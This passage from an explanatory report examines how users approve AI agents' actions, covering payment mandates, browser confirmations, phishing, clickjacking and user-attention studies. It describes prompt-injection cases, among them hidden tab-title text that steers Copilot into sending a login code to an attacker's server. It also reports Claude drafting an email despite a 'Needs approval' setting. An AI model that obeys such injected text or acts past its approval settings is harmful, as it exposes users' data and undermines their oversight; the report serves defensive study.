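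In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google released version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for purchases made while the user is absent, according to its post *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The published sample agents use simulated payment companies.

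The standards work is still under way. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related format for proving what a user approved, as a step towards a common foundation. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

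Shops may have to support several systems. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing what a consumer authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

### What Chrome's agent stops to confirm

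Most websites don't exchange mandates with an agent, so the browser has to decide when to ask. In his December 2025 account of Chrome's design, Parker lists three occasions:

- before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information
- before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, whose stored passwords the model can't access directly
- before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action

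Chrome uses a list to decide when to ask about a sensitive site, so hidden text on a page can't stop it from asking. The rule for consequential actions is less firm. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", and that Google is still working on accuracy in unclear cases. A button labelled "Continue" might open the next page or place the order, and Chrome has to recognise which before it can ask.

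Permission to open a site is also much broader than permission for an action. A user who lets the agent into her bank's website to check whether a refund has arrived hasn't approved any transfers.

At the final step, the agent may ask for permission or ask the user to complete the step herself. In Parker's example, an agent puts T-shirts in a basket, stops at the payment page and offers the user a button to take over. If she then presses the shop's own payment button, the agent cannot substitute a different action. She still has to check the basket, because the agent filled it. Chrome keeps a log of the agent's steps, which may help her see how the items got there.

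Parker explains when Chrome asks, but not whether it compares the action that runs with the one the user approved.

### What permission settings display and what they enforce

Michael and Roesner compared the 21 proposals in their survey with five commercial agents, which they tested in May and June 2026. The proposals give users very different kinds of control:

| What the user can set | Proposals |
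|---|---|
| Nothing directly, because the system predicts the rules | 5 |
| Rules in ordinary language | 6 |
| A choice from a fixed list, such as "Always", "Once" or "Never" | 5 |
| Labels that mark data as private or public | 3 |
| Rules in a structured format | 2 |
| Rules of any kind, including program code | 1 |

The numbers add up to 22 because one system offers two of these options.

Rules in ordinary language are the easiest to write, but the system may enforce something slightly different from what the user wrote. In four of the six systems that accept them, a language model translates the user's sentence into the rule that the software applies, so she can't check the translation by rereading her own sentence.

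Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce rules with ordinary program code or the user's decisions rather than a model's judgement. This makes enforcement more predictable, but none of the 21 includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only three ask the user to judge actions as they come up.

The commercial agents asked much more often, but they didn't always follow their settings. The clearest mismatch was in the Claude chatbot, where users can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for drafts. The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request.

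Claude's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of how the software works, but the log supports the main finding. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A user who chooses "Needs approval" expects to be asked before the tool runs, but here the software treated the request for an email as approval. That inference was plausible, and a draft does little harm, but the user couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking or disconnecting the tool.

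The other agents varied:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve actions in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such permissions to set. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so outside that browser.
- Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, displayed a warning that suggested its permission to delete files would end with the task. The old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened it.
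- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clearly labelled setting for letting a model review actions in the user's place. It was off by default, but once on, it applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner argue that frequently asking users for approval can make them appear to have more control than they do. They also cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found a similar gap between what users approve in a single interaction and the broader authority that takes effect.

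The commercial products are closed-source, so the researchers had to judge them mainly from the outside, and companies may have changed them since. The survey also doesn't classify systems by whether they tie an approval to exact parameters. An agent that always asks for approval could therefore do well in the comparison and still charge €34.40 for an order the user approved at €31.40.

### Previewing a command, an effect or a plan

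Even if the software enforces an approval exactly, the user may not learn what she needs to know, because the same purchase can be described in different ways:

| Preview | In the fish order | What software can check | What the preview leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Click "Place order" | That the agent clicks that button | The price and the other results of the click |
| Effect | Pay the fishmonger €31.40 for cod and mussels | That the final order matches, if the shop or bank takes part | Side effects that nobody listed, such as a weekly subscription |
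| Plan | Buy the fish for the stew for less than €40 | That the order stays within the stated limits | The choices the agent has yet to make |

A command is the easiest action to tie to an approval, because the text the user reads can be the text that runs. But its result often depends on more than its text. A programmer who approves a command to run a script may not know that the agent edited the script a minute earlier. Including the script in the hash would detect edits made after the approval, but it wouldn't help the programmer understand what the script does. A preview of a force-push may also show the exact command without showing whose work it will overwrite.

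An effect is closer to what the user wants to know, but someone has to predict it. The shop can do this reliably for an order, since it sets the price and can sign the result. A program can list the files that a command will delete, though the list may be out of date by the time the command runs. The effect of sending an email is harder to predict, because the address may belong to a mailing list with 400 members even though the preview shows only the text and the address.

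A plan spares the user from approving each step, but she approves it before the details exist. Because she hasn't approved an exact order, software has to check the final order against limits. AP2 does this with "open" mandates, which the user signs before she leaves. They can restrict the shops, items, amount and period in which the agent may pay. The agent later signs the final order itself, and the shop and the wallet check it against her limits. If they don't recognise a limit, they must treat it as not met, and they can ask the user to come back and approve the order directly.

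These checks limit the damage but don't ensure a good purchase. If the user permits any fish from three shops for up to €40, a page with injected text could steer the agent to €39.90 of poor fish from one of them, and every check would pass. AP2's design assumes that injected text may lead to bad choices and relies on the limits to contain the loss.

An agent can also use different previews at different stages. The user might approve a plan that lets it search three shops and fill a basket, since she can easily undo both. Before paying, the agent would have to display the shop, the items and the total, and the shop or the bank would refuse any order that differed from what was displayed. Users who want to inspect the command itself could click a button to see it.

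## When the screen shows something other than what happens

A payment code or an AP2 mandate ties the user's approval to exact details, but she knows those details only from her screen. If the preview shows the fishmonger as the payee but the data behind it names someone else, her approval authorizes a payment to that other payee.

A screen can mislead her in several ways, depending on who controls which part of it:

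- A web page draws something that looks like part of the browser, such as an address bar.
- Software cuts an address or name short, or an attacker picks one that closely resembles another.
- A page covers a button or moves it under the pointer, so that a click lands on something the user didn't choose.
- The model reads text that the user can't see.
- The program that displays the action for approval describes it wrongly.

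### Fake browsers and look-alike addresses

Phishing lures people to a fake website to collect their passwords or other data. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university staff and students to tell which of 19 working websites were genuine (7) and which were fake (12). The participants knew they were looking for fakes, so they probably did better than people who are browsing normally.

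The 22 participants judged an average of 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from guessing. The most successful fake, which fooled 20 of them, was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. One of those fooled had an account at the bank and expert knowledge of security, and thought the address matched his memory of it. Of the two who were not fooled, one noticed the double v and the other noticed an old date on the page. The 20 who were wrong were more confident in their answers, at 4.2 on a five-point scale, than the two who were right, at 3.0.

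Another page, posing as PayPal, imitated Firefox's address bar and security icons and fooled 81% of participants. The imitation was unnecessary for five participants, who judged sites by the content of the page alone and never looked at the browser's own part of the window. They got the five lowest scores.

Participants also mistook real pages for fake ones. For example, 77% of them thought a genuine E*Trade page was fake. The page had a plain design and another company's name in its address.

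The study was small and used a two-decade-old version of Firefox, so its percentages are weak evidence about current browsers. People's trouble reading addresses isn't limited to one browser, though. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger, later phishing study, found that people could give high ratings to an address such as www-wellsfargo.com if it matched the content of the page.

This affects mentions as well as passwords. If a browser lists open tabs by title, the user sees names chosen by whoever made the pages, so she may mention a fake bank believing it is hers. Software is better than people at telling a fake address from a genuine one, because a program that compares addresses character by character never mistakes "vv" for "w". Firefox's exact matching, which disabled a harmless Wikipedia link, has that advantage. But the program needs the genuine address for comparison, and it won't have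 it if the user has only ever opened the fake one.

An attacker can also imitate the assistant itself. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* describes a demonstration by SquareX, a browser security firm, in which malicious browser extensions copied the AI sidebars of Comet and Atlas. SquareX, which has a commercial interest in the claim, contends that Edge, Brave and Firefox are also susceptible.

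Pressing "Allow" in a fake sidebar gives the real agent no permission, as with the counterfeit buttons that Roesner and colleagues considered. But the user may still type a password into the fake sidebar or follow its advice, and she can't use it to check what the real agent is doing.

### Clicks that land on another button

Clickjacking uses the real button, so a successful attack does grant permission. In *Clickjacking* (2012), Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues measured how often it works. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents for what looked like an ordinary one-minute task. Each person randomly received one of 27 versions, most with a simulated attack and many with a defence as well. The analysis covers 2,064 people.

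In one version, a noisy video advert played while the page displayed a false pointer some distance from the real one, so people who aimed at "skip this ad" pressed a webcam permission button. In another, a window asking for access to the person's Google account appeared between the first and second clicks of a double-click. The third was a fast clicking game in which a Facebook "Like" button took the place of a target. A "Like" can reveal an otherwise anonymous visitor's identity to the site's owner.

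| What people were doing | What they clicked | No defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to skip an advert | Webcam permission | 31 of 72 (43%) | 3 of 72 (4%) if the screen froze as the pointer came near the button |
| Double-clicking | Access to a Google account | 43 of 90 (47%) | 0 of 88 if the pointer had to enter the window afresh |
| Playing a game | Facebook "Like" | 83 of 84 (98%) | 45 of 73 (61%) with several defences, including a half-second delay |

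The 43% figure for the advert probably understates how effective the attack is, because only 51% of a comparison group with no attack tried to skip the advert. If the same share tried during the attack, it worked on about 84% of them (43 ÷ 51). Four of the 68 people in the comparison group pressed the webcam button even without an attack, so the 4% who pressed it with the defence is about as low as any defence could get.

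The 98% for the game should be interpreted carefully, because the game was just as successful without any clickjacking. When the "Like" button appeared as the next target, in plain view and with an accurate pointer, 83 of 84 people pressed it. Many of those who played with a defence in place moved the pointer around the button for several seconds and then clicked. No protection for the display can stop that, since they could see exactly what they were pressing. They resemble the tic-tac-toe players who press location buttons only to make a move.

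Huang and colleagues therefore also counted only the people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button, before they had a chance to think about it. By that measure, the defences cut the attack's success from 78 of 84 people to 3 of 73. The researchers had tried asking people whether they meant to click, but stopped relying on the answers because some people denied clicking a button that, according to the logs, they had hovered over and then pressed.

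A confirmation prompt doesn't always protect against a stray click. Huang and colleagues point out that a well-timed double-click can go through both the button and the prompt that follows it. An agent's prompt is at particular risk because it appears whenever the agent reaches a certain step, and a web page may be able to influence when that happens. On a computer with a mouse, requiring the user to move the pointer onto the prompt after it appears would stop this. A phone has no pointer, so its prompt would need a short delay.

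### What browsers did about clickjacking

By 2012, browsers let a site forbid other sites from displaying its pages inside theirs. But *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes*, from the same year, found protection of any kind on only about 15% of the sites it analysed. The ban can't protect a "Like" button, which has to appear on other people's pages, and it didn't stop the double-click attack, because Google's permission page opened in its own window.

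Huang and colleagues proposed that sites mark their sensitive buttons and that the browser check each click on them. The browser takes a picture of what is on the screen at that spot, draws the button separately on a blank background, and cancels the click if the two differ. In their prototype, the check took at most about 31 milliseconds. They also wanted the browser to protect the pointer, which they note Roesner and colleagues had not done with their system-drawn buttons.

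According to Hill (2012), a member of the working group, the World Wide Web Consortium took up the idea in a draft standard that Huang co-edited. Two years later, *Clickjacking Revisited* described five attacks that exploited the limits of human perception and bypassed the draft completely, with success rates from 20% to 99%. The paper found that most possible defences would either make browsers unacceptably awkward to use or fail to protect users fully.

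### Text that only the model reads

Firefox's chatbot sidebar runs a third-party chatbot such as Copilot or Claude. When the user asks for a summary, Firefox writes a prompt containing the page's title, some of the page's text and an instruction to summarize it. The user can read this prompt, which seems to leave little room for hidden text.

ERNW's researchers put instructions for a chatbot in a long page title, which the browser tab cut short. The title was out of view in the chat too, because the window displayed only the end of the prompt unless the user scrolled up, as the researchers explain on Insinuator. The chatbot still received the whole title.

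In the researchers' test, those instructions led Copilot to find a login code in one of the user's emails and send it to a server they controlled. The free version of Copilot could read only the subject, sender and time of an email, but some sites put login codes in the subject line.

The researchers think chatbot companies probably trust the user's prompt more than they trust emails or web pages, because they assume the user wrote it. Here Firefox had put a stranger's words into the prompt, so the chatbot may have treated a sentence the user had neither written nor seen as her own request.

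ERNW published the finding on 16 June 2026, almost eight months after telling Mozilla. Mozilla had limited the length of titles and had also been working on a related public report, *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, which began with a complaint on social media. Early in that discussion, one participant expected little worse than pranks, such as a page that tampers with its own summary. Another then got chatbots to visit outside sites and to save information in the memory they keep for the user, where it could affect later answers.

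In Firefox 148, Mozilla began removing fake markers that a page could use to make its text look like part of Firefox's own prompt. The developer who wrote the change acknowledged that it doesn't solve prompt injection. A commenter suggested also generating summaries without the user's login, which would limit the damage when hidden text gets through.

ERNW considers an attack through the title very unlikely to succeed now, but Firefox still does what made the attack possible, which is to put outside text into a prompt it sends in the user's name. Displaying the whole title would have helped only users who read it. ERNW advises developers to keep outside text out of the user's prompt.

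The prompt could also be wrong without any attacker. According to Mozilla's *Tab title disclosure across pages when using AI chatbot*, if someone used the chatbot in one tab and later in another before Firefox 137, the first tab's title could end up in the second prompt. A user who asked about her webmail and then about a stew recipe might have sent the chatbot the title of her mail page along with the recipe.

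### Three approvals for a transfer that never happened

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. It was the largest theft the industry had seen, and the FBI attributed it to hackers backed by North Korea. The ether was in a cold wallet, an account whose keys a company keeps offline, and three people had to approve any transfer.

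Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called Zhou to say that all the ether was gone.

The approval page had displayed the transfer the signers expected. Zhou wrote that day that all of them had seen the correct destination, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). He had also checked the page's web address, which was the official one. "I double-checked," he said in a live stream quoted in Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise*.

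They actually signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. This gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Their analysis of the altered software supports Zhou's account of what the page displayed.

Every signature was valid, and the network carried out exactly what the three had signed, so binding the approval to the action worked as designed. The mismatch arose earlier, between what the page showed and the data it sent for signing. Having three signers didn't help, because all three relied on the same software to see what they were approving.

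They had another chance to catch it. Zhou signed with a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the signing key and receives the real data. He later admitted he hadn't fully checked the transaction on the device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

Checking might not have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the genuine and altered requests would look on a common wallet program and on one hardware wallet. Both requests appeared mostly as long strings of characters. The most important difference was that the field for the type of operation had changed to 1, and Bybit had knowingly approved a transaction of that type in January. Some devices can't display even this much and ask the owner to sign without seeing the details.

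Rivas and colleagues suggest using a service that checks each transaction against rules the company has set beforehand. A rule that allowed transfers only to Bybit's own accounts would have blocked this one, whatever the page displayed.

### Displays that the agent can't alter

An agent's user is in much the same position as Bybit's signers if an attacker can influence the program that describes the action. Weng (2026) reports in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that many coding agents write their own approval dialogs, and that researchers have shown such dialogs can misstate the action.

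Weng proposes that a program separate from the agent intercept the action just before it runs and build the preview from it. The program shows the preview on a trusted display, a part of the screen that only the browser or operating system can draw, so neither a web page nor the agent can alter it. The agent also can't answer the approval prompt. Its explanation may appear beside the preview, labelled as unverified.

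A trusted display protects what the browser draws there, but a page can still draw a copy somewhere else. The user has to tell the two apart, and five of the 22 people in the phishing study never looked at the browser's part of the window. Coding agents have a further problem in a terminal, a text-only window, because the agent may write to the same window where the prompt appears. Weng considers the protection weakest there and strongest when the prompt appears through a separate channel.

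The preview also has to contain the right details. If an agent asks to delete a folder called "old", the name alone doesn't identify it, because several folders may have that name and "old" may be a shortcut to another location. Ordinary code can follow the shortcut and display the full location. It can also display a web address in full, including the end, which might contain stolen data, and highlight the site's name.

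Displaying the full address prevents the failures caused by shortening, but not those caused by resemblance. The double v, which looks like a w, was fully visible. Full addresses are also long, so a prompt that shows more of the address gives the user more to read.

Commands are harder to describe than addresses. Weng's prototype decodes disguised parts of a command and reads any script the command would run, to check for actions such as sending data off the computer or making files unrecoverable. When it can't determine what a command will do, it has to report this instead of presenting the command as safe.

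Weng tested the prototype on two public collections. One lists ways of misusing ordinary Unix programs, which gave 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of them through without a warning, in every case because the command used a program on its list of trusted tools. The other collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as impossible to inspect.

Those two figures trade off, since a shorter list of trusted tools would let fewer attacks through but interrupt the user even more often. The rate of interruptions in ordinary work could be quite different from the rate in a collection of examples, but at anything near 87% most people would stop reading. Weng also assumes the trusted display and the interception of real actions rather than building them into the prototype, and the tests didn't involve a commercial agent.

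### Checking on a second device

A separate device gives the user a display that malicious software on her computer can't reach. According to Ledger's *What Is Clear Signing?*, the chip that stores the keys in the company's hardware wallets drives the screen directly. The theft from Bybit showed that even a secure screen can display something its owner can't read.

In May 2026, a group of wallet makers and security firms launched a standard to fix that. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a shared registry of plain-language descriptions of what transactions do. Anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust. Bankless' *Ethereum's Clear Signal* counted more than 40 services with published descriptions at launch. Wallets have no registry description to display for other services.

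Attackers could also target the registry, since a false description that passed review would mislead people on a screen they had good reason to trust.

In August the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, announced a grant for WEBCAT, a tool that lets a browser check that a website's code is what its developers published (Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026)). The tool covers only sites that have enrolled, and it can't tell whether the published code is deceptive. In October the foundation pointed out that a valid signature doesn't always guarantee the result the signer wanted, and it is exploring ways for the network to enforce that result.

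For the fish order, the second device could be the user's phone. Her bank sends it the payee and the amount, €31.40, and she compares them with what the agent on her laptop told her. This works as a check only if the details come from the bank, because if the agent's own service sends them, the phone repeats whatever the laptop displayed. Like the European payment code, the bank's message leaves out which fish she is buying.

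## What people notice and understand in a single prompt

Even if the phone displays the fish order correctly, with the right payee and the full €31.40, the user still has to notice those details and understand what the order commits her to.

Researchers test whether people notice part of a prompt by tracking their eyes or asking them afterwards what was on the screen. They test understanding by asking what it meant. Many studies record only what people did, which is weaker evidence of noticing or understanding, because someone who presses "Continue" may have missed a warning, misread it, or read it and disagreed.

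### A permissions page that most people skipped

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people noticed and understood the same permission screen. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel.

In an online survey, 17.5% of 308 Android users said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Since people may exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop. They asked each one to find and install a coupon app while talking through the process, and once the permissions page had gone, they asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they counted:

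- 4 had looked at the permissions
- 10 hadn't looked this time but knew that the page listed them
- 10 didn't know that the page listed permissions at all

One person who didn't know said, "I don't ever pay attention. I just accept and download it." Two others thought the page was legal terms and never read it.

The survey respondents also took a short quiz about what three permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions (about 3%) got them all right. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones to count as correct. By that standard, 21% of answers were correct, and another 32% included at least one correct option.

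The page's wording may have caused some mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under a large heading about services that cost money. About 35% of respondents correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that many people relied on the heading rather than the smaller label beneath it.

People who said they had looked at permissions did better on the quiz but still averaged only 30%, compared with 19% for everyone else. So getting everyone to read the page wouldn't have been enough.

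The page did help some people. A fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. The researchers hoped these people could warn others through app reviews. That wouldn't work for an agent's preview, because nobody else sees the user's fish order before she approves it.

### Missing signs, and an argument about laboratories

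It may be even harder to notice that something is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details of an account online. The bank displayed a picture that each customer had chosen and told customers not to enter their password without it. The researchers made the login page look less safe each time, though the connection to the bank stayed secure throughout:

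| What the researchers changed | Everyone who entered a password | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed "https" and the lock icon | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Also replaced the chosen picture with a maintenance notice | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals fall because the researchers left out people whose actions they couldn't confirm.

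These figures don't separate people who missed a sign from people who ignored it. Some may have read the maintenance notice and believed it, even though it misspelled "maintenance". Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of what people notice. In a study by Whalen and Inkpen, described in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), none of 16 people looked at the lock icon while browsing normally.

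The experiment's set-up also affected how people behaved. Of the 35 participants who played a customer with a made-up account, 22 went past the full-page warning, compared with 8 of the 22 who used their own accounts. The researchers had told 17 of the role-players that their character cared about security, but 12 of them still went past it.

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the laboratory made people look more careless than they are. Participants usually want to please the researchers and finish the task, and here they could finish only by logging in. The university setting may also have reassured them. Three people had refused to take part because of privacy concerns, and Patrick suspects that some of the five who said they had forgotten their login details were worried too. He suggests hiding the bank login inside another task, such as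 preparing an investment plan.

A colleague of one of the researchers replied that only three of the 88 volunteers had mentioned privacy, and that someone who worries about privacy doesn't necessarily check for a lock icon. That is a fair point about recruitment, but a later laboratory study supports Patrick's broader objection. More than 40% of its participants said the setting had influenced them to click through warnings, so the earlier percentages probably overstate what happens in everyday use. Patrick still expects limited success from any safeguard that depends on people noticing a difference.

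### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt worked outside the laboratory, using statistics that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share. In May and June 2013, they recorded what people did after 25.4 million browser warnings, which filled the page and advised the user to turn back.

People continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing, depending on the browser and the type of warning. For warnings that the browser couldn't verify a secure connection, the figure was 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

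Design may explain part of that gap, because Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. But Firefox also remembered the user's choice by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so someone with good reason to trust a site could be counted many times in Chrome's figure. In Firefox, a fifth of the people who continued changed a default setting as they did so, which suggests that at least some of them were thinking about what they were doing.

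Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to help people understand the risk or, failing that, to get them to turn back (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). The new warning replaced terms such as "security certificate" with the title "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers stealing passwords, messages or credit card details. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, while the option to continue was behind a plain "Advanced" link.

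After the release, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, but understanding hardly improved. The researchers used 7,537 responses to short surveys to compare the new text with four browsers' warnings. The new text made people slightly better at identifying the source of the threat, but overall understanding remained low for every version. In earlier research, one person who had just seen such a warning thought it was about cookies.

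So a warning can protect people who don't understand it, as long as its designer knows which answer is usually safer. Approving an agent's action is different, because a design that favors refusal also blocks actions the user wants. If a prompt to pay the fishmonger had a bright "Refuse" button and a hidden "Pay" link, it might prevent some fraud, but it would also stop many legitimate purchases. If the software could identify fraudulent payments, it could block them without asking. When it can't, the decision depends on the user understanding the order.

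### Supervising an agent that is going wrong

Someone supervising an agent is also trying to get something done, which may leave little attention for security. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. The participants didn't know that the researchers had arranged attacks on the agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. In another, the agent exaggerated a travel company's price to promote a competitor.

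The researchers compared three kinds of warning and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

- With one general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something.
- With a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, 20.0% did.
- With an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% did.

Only 24% of the people shown the general notice noticed it. Even fewer people could explain what had gone wrong, apparently 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert, though the paper isn't consistent about what these figures measure. It also gives two different sets of group sizes, and one table counts 85 of the 303 participants as noticing an attack, more than the three rates would suggest. The ranking of the three warnings is more believable than the exact percentages.

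The alert helped most when participants could easily check the agent's work. With a cover letter, it raised the share of participants who noticed something from 6.3% to 40%. With travel options, where checking took more work, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

People who missed the attack despite seeing reminders or alerts often said afterwards that they trusted the agent more. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. A prompt that the user notices but misunderstands could therefore make her less careful.

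*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Each test site had one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an unwanted item added to the shopping basket. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, doing eight more. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

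Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. The paper says that supervision helped in 14 cases, apparently counting the ties. The improvement was sometimes large, as with a harmful default setting that 80.0% of supervisors dealt with, compared with 33.3% of people working alone. But Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation at that point in an earlier test, so a similar request may explain part of the difference.

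They also seem to have noticed less. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising an agent and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but the interviews help explain it. Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, without spotting the manipulation. They also tended to look only at the option the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

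Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. But when the agent explicitly asked for approval, participants almost always examined the action before confirming. This is evidence for confirmation prompts, although people watching a recording in an hour-long study may be more attentive than people using an agent for an everyday task such as ordering dinner.

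### Ways to raise attention, and what they cost

**Delays.** Huang and colleagues' clickjacking defences, which included a half-second delay, prevented nearly all the clicks that people made before they had time to react. Half a second barely slows the user, but it is too short for her to read an order, and during a longer delay she may look at something else.

**Forced interaction.** Requiring extra clicks to continue past a browser warning makes people 2% to 15% more likely to heed it, according to earlier research that Felt and colleagues cite in their work on Chrome. They think the effort deters some people, and that hiding the option to continue suggests that continuing isn't recommended. The extra click also keeps the warning on the screen slightly longer. However, it slows down everyone who has a good reason to continue, and it doesn't show that they have understood the warning.

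A prompt can also show more of the information the user needs and highlight the parts that matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, and the request doesn't show the file's contents, so the user can't see the problem even by reading every word.

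The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests like this, with 20 people using each of four prompts. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
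| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the result summarised and the relevant steps highlighted | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last prompt included a quote of the user's instruction and a note that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice details. It didn't indicate whether this broke the instruction, so the user still had to compare the two.

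Understanding and decisions improved together, unlike with Chrome's warning. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it better is less certain. After adjustment, the summary and highlighting reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers didn't test highlighting on its own. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

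The clearest drawback is that the last prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, which would add roughly 28 minutes to a day with 100 approvals. Participants also found it considerably more demanding.

The other drawback is that people refuse more legitimate work, which matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and only 10 are unsafe. At the rates in the table, switching from the short description to the last prompt would prevent about three unsafe actions and lead the user to refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. This is only an illustration, because people would probably behave differently if they rarely saw attacks. Still, it suggests saving the longer prompt for actions that could do serious harm.

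### What two courts accepted as agreement

Courts also have to decide what counts as agreement when nobody knows what a person read. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US federal appeals court considered whether people who had clicked a button to download a free Netscape program were bound by licence terms that required arbitration instead of a lawsuit. The page mentioned the terms only below the button, where visitors had to scroll to see them.

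The court decided that these users hadn't agreed to the terms, because a reasonably careful person wouldn't have known the terms were there. The scroll bar might have shown that the page continued, but that wasn't enough. The court looked for a reasonably conspicuous notice and an act that clearly expressed agreement. Under that test, terms can bind someone who never reads them if she had a fair chance to see them and then clearly accepted.

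In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked isn't valid consent to tracking cookies. A company running an online prize draw had used such a box, which visitors could untick. Someone who leaves it ticked may not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the draw didn't count as consent to the cookies either.

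The court required an active choice about the cookies themselves and clear information, including how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could access them. Tang and colleagues' results support the court's doubts about defaults, since two-thirds of the people working alone failed to deal with the harmful default.

Similar problems arise with AI agents, although neither case involved one and contract law and privacy law have different purposes. If a prompt mentioned a weekly fish subscription only below the "Approve" button, the user would have no more reason to know about it than Netscape's users had to know about the licence. Her open webmail tab is like the pre-ticked box, because she has merely left something as it was. Mentioning the tab would be an active choice, but she might still not know what the agent would do with her email.

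Both courts asked what a person had a fair opportunity to know and what she did, which a company can document. Neither required proof that she understood, so someone could meet either test and still fail the Android quiz.

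## How attention falls when prompts repeat

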